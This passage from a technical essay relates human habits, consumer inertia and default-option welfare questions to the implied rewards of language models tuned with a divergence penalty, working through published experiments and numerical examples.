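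That is good evidence for the size of the effect but weaker evidence for its cause. Gershman estimated P(a) from a moving average over the last five trials, so the term is large for actions the person has recently repeated. A habit that grows with use would also be strong for those actions, and the comparison didn't include a model of such a habit.

*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) proposes a model in which taking an action strengthens it directly, whatever the outcome. A simple way to write this is to move the habit strength H(a) a small fraction of the way toward one when the agent takes action a, and the same fraction of the way toward zero when it does something else. If the fraction is 1% and the agent always repeats the action, H rises from zero to 0.10 after ten choices and 0.63 after 100. Miller and colleagues show that their model reproduces both perseveration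 and the persistence of an action after its outcome loses value.

The default and habit accounts are similar. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) compares habit models of this type with a default policy that an agent learns by practice. In the habit models, a habit shifts toward the action the agent took, whereas the default shifts toward the probabilities with which the agent chose among its actions. If the customer was 60% likely to order the sandwich but ordered soup, her habit would shift toward soup, while her default would shift toward a 60% chance of the sandwich. The paper's model also limits how complex the default can become, so the default forms more slowly.

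*Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* (2024) points out that some people tend to alternate. A derived default always favours the more frequent action, so it can't explain alternation by itself. The other two accounts allow for alternation if κ or θ is negative, but neither explains why the parameter would be negative.

### Changing reward, load and practice

The habit agent described earlier picks A 80% of the time although it prefers B by 0.811, so its repetition term is 2.197 at λ = 1. With the default held fixed, the formulas give these shares of A under each account.

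| Change | Reward account | Default account | Habit account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gap between the outcomes doubled | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| λ doubled | 67% | 86% | 86% |
| Both outcomes made worthless | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both made worthless, λ doubled | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| More practice, same choice shares | 80% | 80% | Rises, then levels off |

We can separate the accounts by varying mental load, but not by changing the outcomes alone. Mental load raises λ, which weakens a taste for repetition along with every other taste. Under the reward account, the agent behaves exactly like the earlier preference agent. This is reasonable because it does prefer A once we count the pleasure of repeating it.

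Practice should help tell a default from a habit. A default that already matches the agent's average behaviour doesn't change when the agent repeats the same mixture of actions a thousand more times, whereas a habit can keep growing. The difference may be hard to see, because an agent that learns its default slowly will also show a practice effect until the default matches its average behaviour.

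The evidence mostly suggests that habits come from repetition rather than stored value. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response independently of the reward it earned. Responses made more often were stronger habits at test, and this kind of habit was largely unrelated to value-based measures. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) fitted models to practised action sequences and also found that people learned them through repetition alone, with a strength that depended on the number of repetitions. But frequent actions also have a high derived default, so neither result rules out the default account.

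Comparing fast and slow responses is more useful. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people learned two sets of responses and then had to switch between them. Those with extra training were more biased toward the better-practised set when they responded within about 0.5 to 1 second, but most of this difference had disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds. If hurrying raises λ, a bias caused by a taste for repetition should have been weaker under time pressure, so the result counts against the reward account.

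In an existing data set, Lai and Gershman also found that people's bias toward frequent actions was related to memory load, meaning the number of images they had to learn. They caution that the experiment wasn't designed to show whether the bias rises steadily with load, and that motor habits may operate alongside any bias due to limited capacity.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists usually test for habit by removing the reason for an action. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat its fill or makes the food nauseating. The rat is then returned to the lever, which no longer delivers food. A moderately trained rat presses less than it would for food it still wants, but an extensively trained rat keeps pressing, which researchers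 call a habit.

In the model, let w be what a press is worth after subtracting the effort. Then

log odds of pressing = w/λ + log [ π0(press) / π0(not press) ]

When w is zero, only the default remains. A rat that presses 60% of the time for nothing has a 60% default, and the experimenter doesn't need to know λ to work that out. (Under the habit account the same 60% measures the strength of the habit, as the table above showed.)

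The measurement depends on w, the leftover desire for the outcome, being zero. A person with an even default and a leftover desire of 0.5λ would press 62% of the time, which looks like a weak habit. Making the outcome harmful removes the leftover desire but also makes the default harder to detect. If each press loses 3λ, someone with a 60% default presses 7% of the time and someone with an even default presses 5% of the time, a difference that few experiments could detect. Someone with a 90% default would still press 31% of the time.

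In a related task, a cue associated with an outcome prompts the action that used to produce it. In their review of this task, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) report that weak or incomplete devaluation of the outcome, such as letting people eat their fill, left the prompted action intact, while strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. By this arithmetic, a finite default would behave the same way.

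Researchers often report the difference between responses for a valued outcome and responses for a devalued one. That difference depends on both the default policy and the information cost, so it can't separate them on its own.

| Person | Presses, valued | Presses, devalued | Difference | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even default, λ = 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points | 2 |
| 90% default, λ = 1 | 99% | 90% | 9 points | 2 |
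| Even default, λ = 2 | 73% | 50% | 23 points | 1 |

A stronger default and a higher information cost both shrink the difference in percentages. In log odds, the default cancels and the difference measures only λ. An experimenter looking for a habit should therefore measure how often people press for the worthless outcome, as well as the difference.

De Wit and colleagues raise a similar worry based on their data, suggesting that compulsive patients fail devaluation tests because their goal-directed control is weak, not because they form habits too readily. In the model's terms, weak control is closer to a high λ than to a strong default.

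### Human habits are hard to produce

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same result in people as in rats. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, ate one of them until they no longer wanted it, and then could press again. The 16 people with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had eaten, but the 15 with three days of training did not.

De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to show that extra training produces habits, twice using Tricomi's task. In one experiment, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks, after either two or 33 training trials with each signal. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes. Students with more training were no more likely to keep trying to avoid the shock from that electrode.

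Two later replications of Tricomi's study, by Pool and colleagues at several sites and by Gera and colleagues in a scanner, also found no effect of training. In both, most participants hadn't adjusted their responses at all. Both teams concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit, which would have left little for more training to add.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat their winnings during the test, so a full person might still collect crisps for later. In their own version, 107 students earned diamonds and gold bars worth money. Of these, 55 trained for two blocks on one day and 52 trained for 12 blocks over three days. A message then announced that either the diamonds or the gold bars would reduce their earnings from then on.

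Both groups cut back sharply on the costly item, and the amount of training did not significantly affect how much they cut back (p = 0.17). A cluster analysis put 36 of the 107 students in a less responsive group. That group contained 44% of the students with brief training but 23% of those with extended training, the opposite of what a growing habit would produce. Students who still rated the costly item as relatively pleasant adjusted less (correlation 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the earlier data, with correlations of 0.20 for Pool's participants and 0.28 for Gera's.

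This is a serious problem for the claim that one day of training creates a strong habit, but the students could still have had a moderate default that was outweighed by the money they now lost by pressing. The correlations are also too small to explain most of the variation between people, although a single pleasantness rating is a crude measure of desire. The evidence for no training effect is weak, since the Bayesian analysis favoured the model without one by a factor of only 1.6.

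A different test has also failed to detect habits formed by longer training. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. People with three days of training reduced their key presses as much as people with less training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) attributes such failures to laboratory conditions. Everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar places and with practice spread out over time, and a few dense laboratory sessions may not reproduce those conditions.

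Perhaps people form habits in these experiments but have enough time to override them. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in all. They then made people respond to each picture on a beep, which came between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after the picture appeared. One group, of 29 people, had to withhold some responses because they now led to a worthless outcome. For the other 28 people, the correct response to some pictures had switched, a test known as remapping.

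The two tests gave conflicting results. In the remapping group, old responses fell by 28 percentage points between the shortest and longest preparation times, as expected if people are more likely to act from habit when hurried. In the devaluation group, responses for the worthless outcome rose by about six points with extra time instead of falling, though much of that rise came from two people who did the opposite of what they were told.

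The remapping and devaluation results may disagree because a default covers every available action, including doing nothing. Remapping measures how strongly the default favours the old key over the new one, while devaluation measures how strongly it favours pressing over holding back. Hurried people held back more in general, failing to respond on 21.5% of trials with the shortest preparation times even when the outcome was still valuable. Once Rafei and colleagues corrected for this, the devaluation group also looked slightly more habitual under time pressure, but the effect was far smaller than in remapping.

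Some of those errors were probably lapses of memory. Before the test, participants matched pictures to outcomes correctly 79% of the time, down from 93% at the start of training. Those who remembered less tended to look more habitual. A person who has forgotten which response leads to the worthless outcome will keep making it even without a habit.

### When a model leaves repetition out

Many researchers infer habits and values from a fitted learning model. In the usual version, the agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of each action's value and, after taking an action, moves that action's estimate a fraction α (the learning rate) toward the outcome. If the agent also tends to repeat actions and the model has no term for this, the tendency will affect the estimates of the model's other parameters.

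Katahira (2018), in *The statistical structures of reinforcement learning with asymmetric value updates*, showed that if a model has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises but leaves out the tendency to repeat past choices, the estimated rate for good surprises will be too large relative to the rate for bad ones. The researcher may then report that people are optimists who ignore bad news.

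A calculation from the choice formula shows how. Suppose outcomes are 1 or 0 and both actions start with an estimate of one half. A win raises the chosen action's estimate by α/2, and a loss lowers it by the same amount. Let λ be such that, with no repetition term, the agent repeats its choice 70% of the time after a win and 30% after a loss (log odds of +0.847 and −0.847). Now add a repetition term of 0.5.

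| | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds of repeating | 1.347 | −0.347 |
| Share of repeats | 79% | 41% |
| Learning rate inferred without a repetition term | 1.59α | 0.41α |

The agent learns equally from wins and losses, but appears to learn 3.9 times as much from wins. If the repetition term were above 0.847, the agent would repeat itself more often than not even after losing, and the model could explain this only with a negative learning rate. A researcher who allowed only one learning rate would underestimate it by only about 6% here, but would mispredict what the agent does after wins and after losses.

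Including a repetition term corrects the estimate but doesn't explain why the agent repeats its choices. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) fitted a model with separate weights for reward and repetition, then simulated mice with the same learning parameters but different repetition weights. The simulated mice earned most when the repetition weight was close to that of the real mice, and less when it was much higher or lower. But they could earn even more with a larger reward weight and a slower learning rate, and then repetition gave no further benefit. So repetition was useful to the mice only given their other limits. This is roughly what we would expect of a good default in an agent with a high information cost, although the model doesn't include an information cost.

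### Inertia in the market

Economists face the same problem when they study shoppers. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished two reasons why people who did something last year are more likely to do it this year. Doing it may have changed them, which economists call state dependence, or they may differ from other people in lasting ways.

Differences in taste can look like habit in sales records. Suppose that in one town half of all shoppers buy brand A 80% of the time, the other half buy it 20% of the time, and last week's purchase has no effect on this week's. Among those who bought A last week, 68% buy it again. In a second town, all shoppers have the same tastes, but each has a 68% chance of repeating last week's purchase. The sales records of both towns show the same rates of repeating and switching from one week to the next.

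Three weeks of purchases are enough to tell fixed tastes from inertia. If tastes are fixed, the order of purchases doesn't matter, so the sequences AAB and ABA are equally common, at 8% each. With inertia, AAB makes up 11% of sequences and ABA 5%. A temporary discount also distinguishes the two. If it raises A's share from 50% to 60% for one week, A's share the following week is 54% in the town with inertia and 50% in the town with fixed tastes.

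Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied household purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They found inertia even after allowing tastes to differ between households in a very flexible way. They concluded that buying a brand creates a form of loyalty to it, and that this explanation fitted the data better than the costs of searching or learning about other brands.

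An analyst can express loyalty in money by dividing its effect on the log odds by the effect of price. If last week's purchase adds 0.8 to the log odds and a ten-cent discount adds 0.2, loyalty is worth 40 cents. But the analyst can't tell from prices whether that loyalty is a taste or a default. As with the earlier habit agent, distracting shoppers would raise the money value of a default but not that of a taste.

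The sums are larger in health insurance. Handel (2013), in *Adverse selection and inertia in health insurance markets*, used records from a large firm that changed its health plans and required every employee to make a new choice. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even as premiums changed. The required choices helped show what employees wanted when they had no default, and new employees, who also had to choose, could be compared with those who could keep their existing plan. Handel estimated that the average employee's inertia was worth about $2,000 a year.

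That figure measures how much better another plan had to be before a typical employee would switch. It doesn't show how much she valued staying in her current plan. She might dread the paperwork, in which case switching really would be unpleasant for her, or she might never have looked at the other plans.

### Does a default deserve any weight?

Suppose an employee would gain $300 a year from a better plan, and her measured inertia is $2,000. If all of that inertia is effort she would actually have to make, forcing her to choose leaves her $1,700 worse off in the first year. If none of it is, she gains $300. She breaks even if 15% of her inertia is such effort, but we can't infer the percentage from her choices alone.

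Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, examine this problem for American workplace pensions, where many workers stay at the default contribution rate their employer sets. They consider several explanations, including the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring on the suggested rate. The best default and how much workers gain from it depend on which explanation is right and on which of a worker's choices the analyst accepts as evidence of what is good for her.

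The capacity model assumes an answer to this dispute, since it subtracts the information cost from the agent's welfare. Even so, the effect of switching to B depends on who makes the choice. An assistant that always picked B for the habit agent would give it the gain of 0.65 calculated earlier. If the agent had to pick B every time itself, at λ = 1 it would use an extra 2.26 nats, for a net loss of 1.61. So a person can be right to stick with her default and still be better off if someone else overrides it. Under the reward account, she would be worse off, because the assistant would take away a pleasure worth more than the difference between the options.

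Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to infer what people prefer without deciding why they follow a default. They start with people who would make the same choice whatever the default. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50% of workers join a pension when they have to sign up and 90% join when they have to opt out. If nobody would reject the default in both cases, 50% would join either way, 10% would stay out either way, and 40% would follow the default. Five out of six of the 60% who choose consistently want the pension, but the share of all workers who want it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

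Narrowing that range requires knowing how the 40% differ from everyone else. In the capacity model, a worker may keep the default because she is nearly indifferent, in which case a bad default does her little harm. Or she may care a great deal but have a high information cost, in which case a bad default can do her a lot of harm. Both workers behave the same way, signing nothing and keeping the employer's default.

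## Language models tuned with a penalty for leaving a reference model

For many language models, the default policy is a file on the developer's computer, and anyone who has the file can calculate the probability it gives any reply. An analyst has to infer the default policy of a worker or a shopper, so these models allow a more direct test of the formula than people do.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer first trains a language model to imitate good replies. People then choose between two of its replies at a time, and the developer fits a reward model whose scores predict those choices. Finally, she trains the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective of this last step as expected reward minus λ times the divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it was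 when the step began. The reference model is the default policy, π0.

The developer chooses λ, which doesn't measure the effort of thinking. It is set partly to keep the language model close to the replies that the reward model can score accurately, and partly to keep its replies varied. The penalty applies only during training. The reward is likewise a score that training maximizes, and recovering it from a finished model doesn't show that the model has desires.

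### The reward implied by two models

Treat the prompt x as the state and the whole reply y as the action. Solving the earlier formula for a single choice for the reward then gives

r(x,y) = λ log [ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ] + λ log Z(x)

The last term only makes the probabilities sum to one, so it is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Someone with both models and λ can therefore calculate the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, but not between replies to different prompts.

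Rafailov and colleagues used this equation to simplify training. They assumed that people choose reply y over reply y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is r(x,y) − r(x,y′). The constant cancels from the gap, which leaves only the two models' probabilities. A developer can then fit the language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every reward equals λ times the log ratio for some model, plus a constant for each prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the method applies the divergence penalty implicitly, through the reference model.

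Suppose a prompt has two possible replies.

| | Reference model | Tuned model | Log ratio | Log probability, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.118 | −0.223 |
| Second reply | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.693 | −1.609 |

The tuned model gives the first reply four times out of five, but tuning made that reply less likely and doubled the probability of the second. The log probability under the tuned model is 1.386 higher for the first reply, whereas the log ratio of tuned to reference probability is 0.811 higher for the second. The earlier habit agent and preference agent have the same numbers, but here we know the default. If training reached its optimum, the second reply therefore received 0.811λ more reward, and the habit agent's account is correct.

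A developer could check this by tuning again from the same reference model with half the λ. The share of the first reply should fall to 64%, as the habit agent's did, rather than rise to 94%. This repeats the third view's experiment but avoids its main weakness, because the developer can keep the reward model and the reference model unchanged.

### Reading a reward from the model's own probabilities

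Some researchers read a reward from a single model, without a reference. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from the logits, which are the raw scores a language model converts into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). They treat each logit as the long-run value of choosing that token. With V(s) as the value of the text so far, calculated from the logits, the reward for a token is

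r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

This is the formula from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues with no discounting. When we add up the rewards over a reply, the intermediate values cancel, leaving λ log π(y|x) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The whole-reply reward therefore has the same form as it would if the default were uniform.

A uniform default over tokens would produce gibberish, so this reading attributes ordinary grammar to the reward, along with whatever else is common in the training text. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A developer may want the model to recognize the misconception without asserting it half the time. If the misconception and the truth are equally common in the text, and equally long and easy to phrase, the reward inferred from the model's probabilities is the same for both.

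Li, Xu and colleagues derive their reward from a theory of where the training text came from. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the theory as assuming that the text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. If the writers were such experts and their default policy were uniform, the replies they gave more often would be the better ones. Their true reward would still be ambiguous, so Li, Xu and colleagues prove a bound only on errors in comparing two replies to the same prompt.

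The division of reward between tokens is less certain. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that pretrained logits are the long-run values, because the two training problems have the same set of solutions. But that set contains many solutions, since adding any number c(s) to all the logits in state s leaves the probabilities and the training objective unchanged. It does change each token's reward, by c(s) − c(s'). This is potential shaping again, so the ranking of whole replies stays the same, but the logits can't establish that a particular word earned the reward.

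### What the tests found

Li, Xu and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, a set of paired replies in which one is better. Their reward, computed from the probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, picked the better reply 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four reward models trained by other developers scored 70.1%, and asking the same Qwen model whether each answer was correct scored 64.6%. Their reward scored 85% on chat and 91% on safety, but only 57% on maths and 53% on code, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been tuned to follow instructions, so its probabilities reflect both that tuning and the text it was first trained on.

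The reward also changes with the instructions. With a system prompt for academic users, the reply such users preferred got the higher reward in 77% of pairs, but with a prompt for entertainment this fell to 30% of the same pairs. The reward can therefore be adapted to different uses, but an analyst has to report the prompt along with it.

Li, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on its own reward, which raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The choice formula suggests a modest explanation, that training made the model give its most likely answers more consistently. If the penalty is measured from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.01, and the reward is that model's log probability, the best policy raises each reply's original probability to the power 101. Odds of 1.1 to 1 between two replies would become about 15,000 to 1. Even a much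 smaller shift would improve the score of a model whose most likely answer is often right, whether or not its probabilities measure a reward.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compares a log ratio with a model's own log probability as rewards for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained four pretrained models to imitate 100,000 demonstrations and saved a copy of each halfway through. They then trained each finished model further, separately with each reward. The first reward for a token was the log ratio of the finished model's probability to the halfway copy's, and the second was the finished model's log probability alone. GPT-4o judged the results against the finished model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

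| Model | AlpacaEval, log ratio | AlpacaEval, own probability | Arena-Hard, log ratio | Arena-Hard, own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 49.8% | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 46.6% | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0% | 44.5% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 50.6% | 58.9% | 48.1% |

The log ratio did better in every case, and training on the model's own probabilities mostly made the model worse. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to length. Every token's log probability is zero or negative, so each extra token lowers the total. If every token has probability one half, a reply of 10 tokens scores −6.9 and one of 20 tokens scores −13.9. Dividing by the halfway copy's probability largely cancels this bias. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) instead defines the reward as the average log probability per token, with no reference model.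 That corrects for length but keeps the uniform default, so in the earlier two-reply example it would still favour the first reply if the two were equally long.

These win rates show that the log ratio is a useful training signal, but not that it recovered a reward, because imitating demonstrations involves no penalty for leaving the halfway copy. Li, Vu and colleagues describe their log ratio as the competence gained in the second half of training, and chose the halfway copy because earlier and later ones worked less well. An analyst trying to recover the reward behind a model's tuning has to use the same reference as the developer.

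### Any two models imply a reward

If two models both give every reply some probability, the log ratio of those probabilities is a reward that would turn one model into the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use this to compare Gemma and Llama, two families of models from different developers. The formula gives a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although nobody made Llama by tuning Gemma.

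Christian and colleagues found that raw log ratios gave too much weight to tokens that both models almost never produce. If a stray symbol has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁸ in the other, its log ratio is 9.2. A word that rises from 10% to 60% has a log ratio of only 1.8. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the word a score of 0.63 and the symbol almost zero. To test this score, they trained a version of Gemma to use ten words about authority more often, and it picked out those words better than the alternatives they tried.

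They then asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word. Going from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The models' log probabilities differed similarly even before instruction tuning, with Llama ranking words about achievement higher and Gemma ranking words about relationships higher.

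The drawback of the weighting is that the score measures visible changes in behaviour rather than reward. A reply with a large reward but a small probability in both models scores close to zero. In the two-reply example, the second reply scores +0.10 and the first −0.10, although their log ratios are +0.69 and −0.12.

Christian and colleagues also found that the reward itself can carry traces of a pretrained model. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and reward models built from Llama and Gemma differed in the same way as the two language models, even with identical preference data and training. So a perfectly recovered reward may still reflect the pretrained model as well as the choices of the people who compared the replies.

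### Whether the implied reward predicts new judgments

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether log ratios predict which of two new replies people or graders would prefer. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same six language models, using the same preferences. One kind used the log ratio as its score, while the other, an explicit reward model, calculated a score from the language model's internal representation of the reply. The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair correctly after training on general chat.

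| Test replies | Log ratio | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kind | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| Paraphrased or translated replies | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Maths and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

The log ratio did worse on familiar material and better on maths and code. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to favour replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. The log ratio ranked the original replies perfectly, but it ranked reworded replies correctly only about 2% of the time, nearly always favouring disagreement. The explicit reward model made no errors.

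Their explanation is that a model's probabilities must sum to one, so tuning that makes one way of agreeing more likely can make a paraphrase that would have fitted in the same place less likely. The log ratio correctly measures that drop, but the people who chose the original reply might have liked the paraphrase just as much. Leaving out the reference model didn't close the gap, so the default isn't the problem.

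A high implied reward also doesn't mean that the model will produce the reply, because under the choice formula a reply's probability depends on the default as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues trained a model on a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's log ratio distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new puzzles, yet the model never generated a correct route. For example, if tuning raises a correct route's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹, its log ratio is 2.3, but the route remains far too rare to appear.

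### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that training reached the optimum. If the developer in the two-reply example had stopped when the tuned model gave the replies probabilities of 85% and 15%, the log ratio would give a reward gap of 0.46λ instead of 0.81λ. The estimated gap can even have the wrong sign, because training on some replies also changes the probabilities of others, as in the paraphrase experiment. With direct preference optimization, if everyone prefers the same reply, the fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on when the developer stops training.

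Developers may also tune a model in several stages, with a new reference each time. If each stage reaches its optimum, the log ratio of the last model to the first is r₁/λ₁ + r₂/λ₂, plus a constant for the prompt. Suppose the first stage's reward is one unit higher for the second reply, with λ₁ = 0.5, and the next stage's reward is three units higher for the first reply. The combined log ratio then favours the first reply by 1 if λ₂ = 1, but the second reply by 0.5 if λ₂ = 2. An analyst who lacks the intermediate model can't separate the two rewards.

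Within one stage, not knowing λ again doesn't change the ranking, but predictions of people's judgments depend on its value. In the two-reply example, under direct preference optimization, the same two models imply that 69% of people would choose the second reply over the first if λ = 1, and 52% if λ = 0.1.

Sampling temperature is a separate setting that users or developers apply after training. For a one-token reply, a temperature of T multiplies the log odds by 1/T. Li, Xu and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 and tested at 0.6. At 0.6, the tuned model in the two-reply example would give the first reply 91% of the time instead of 80%. An analyst who compared this 91% with the reference model's 90% at a temperature of 1.0 would wrongly conclude that tuning had favoured the first reply. If she sampled both models at 0.6, she would get the direction of the change right but overstate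 its size in log odds by two thirds. With longer replies, the sampler adjusts each token separately, so no single factor corrects the result.

Some training has no divergence penalty. Any probability the model then gives to replies with less than the highest reward reflects incomplete training or the limits of the network. An analyst can still calculate a log ratio, but it measures how far training moved the model, and there is no λ to convert it into reward.

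### The developer and the outsider

A developer who kept her files has the reference model, the tuned model, λ and often the reward model. She can test the formula by plotting the log ratio of each reply's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model against the reply's reward score. For replies to a single prompt, the points should lie on a line with slope 1/λ. If they don't, training stopped before reaching the optimum or the network couldn't represent it.

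An outsider may be able to use samples in place of the two models' probabilities. *IR³* (2026) proposes mixing one reply from the tuned model with several from the baseline and training a separate network to identify the reply from the tuned model. The chance that reply i came from the tuned model is proportional to π(yᵢ|x)/π0(yᵢ|x), because the baseline probability of the whole set is a common factor. The network's scores therefore estimate r/λ. In the two-reply example, if a set contains one of each reply, the second came from the tuned model with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, which again gives log odds of 0.811. The method still needs samples from the right baseline.

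Someone who has only the final model cannot compute the log ratio or make these comparisons, so they must assume a default policy, as under the first view.

An outsider who finds an earlier version of the model may still not have the reference model used in tuning. Suppose the pretrained model gave two replies equal probability, imitation training moved them to 90% and 10%, and tuning with the penalty then moved them to 80% and 20%. If the developer published only the pretrained and final models, the outsider would calculate a log ratio that favours the first reply by 1.386, even though the reward used in tuning favoured the second.
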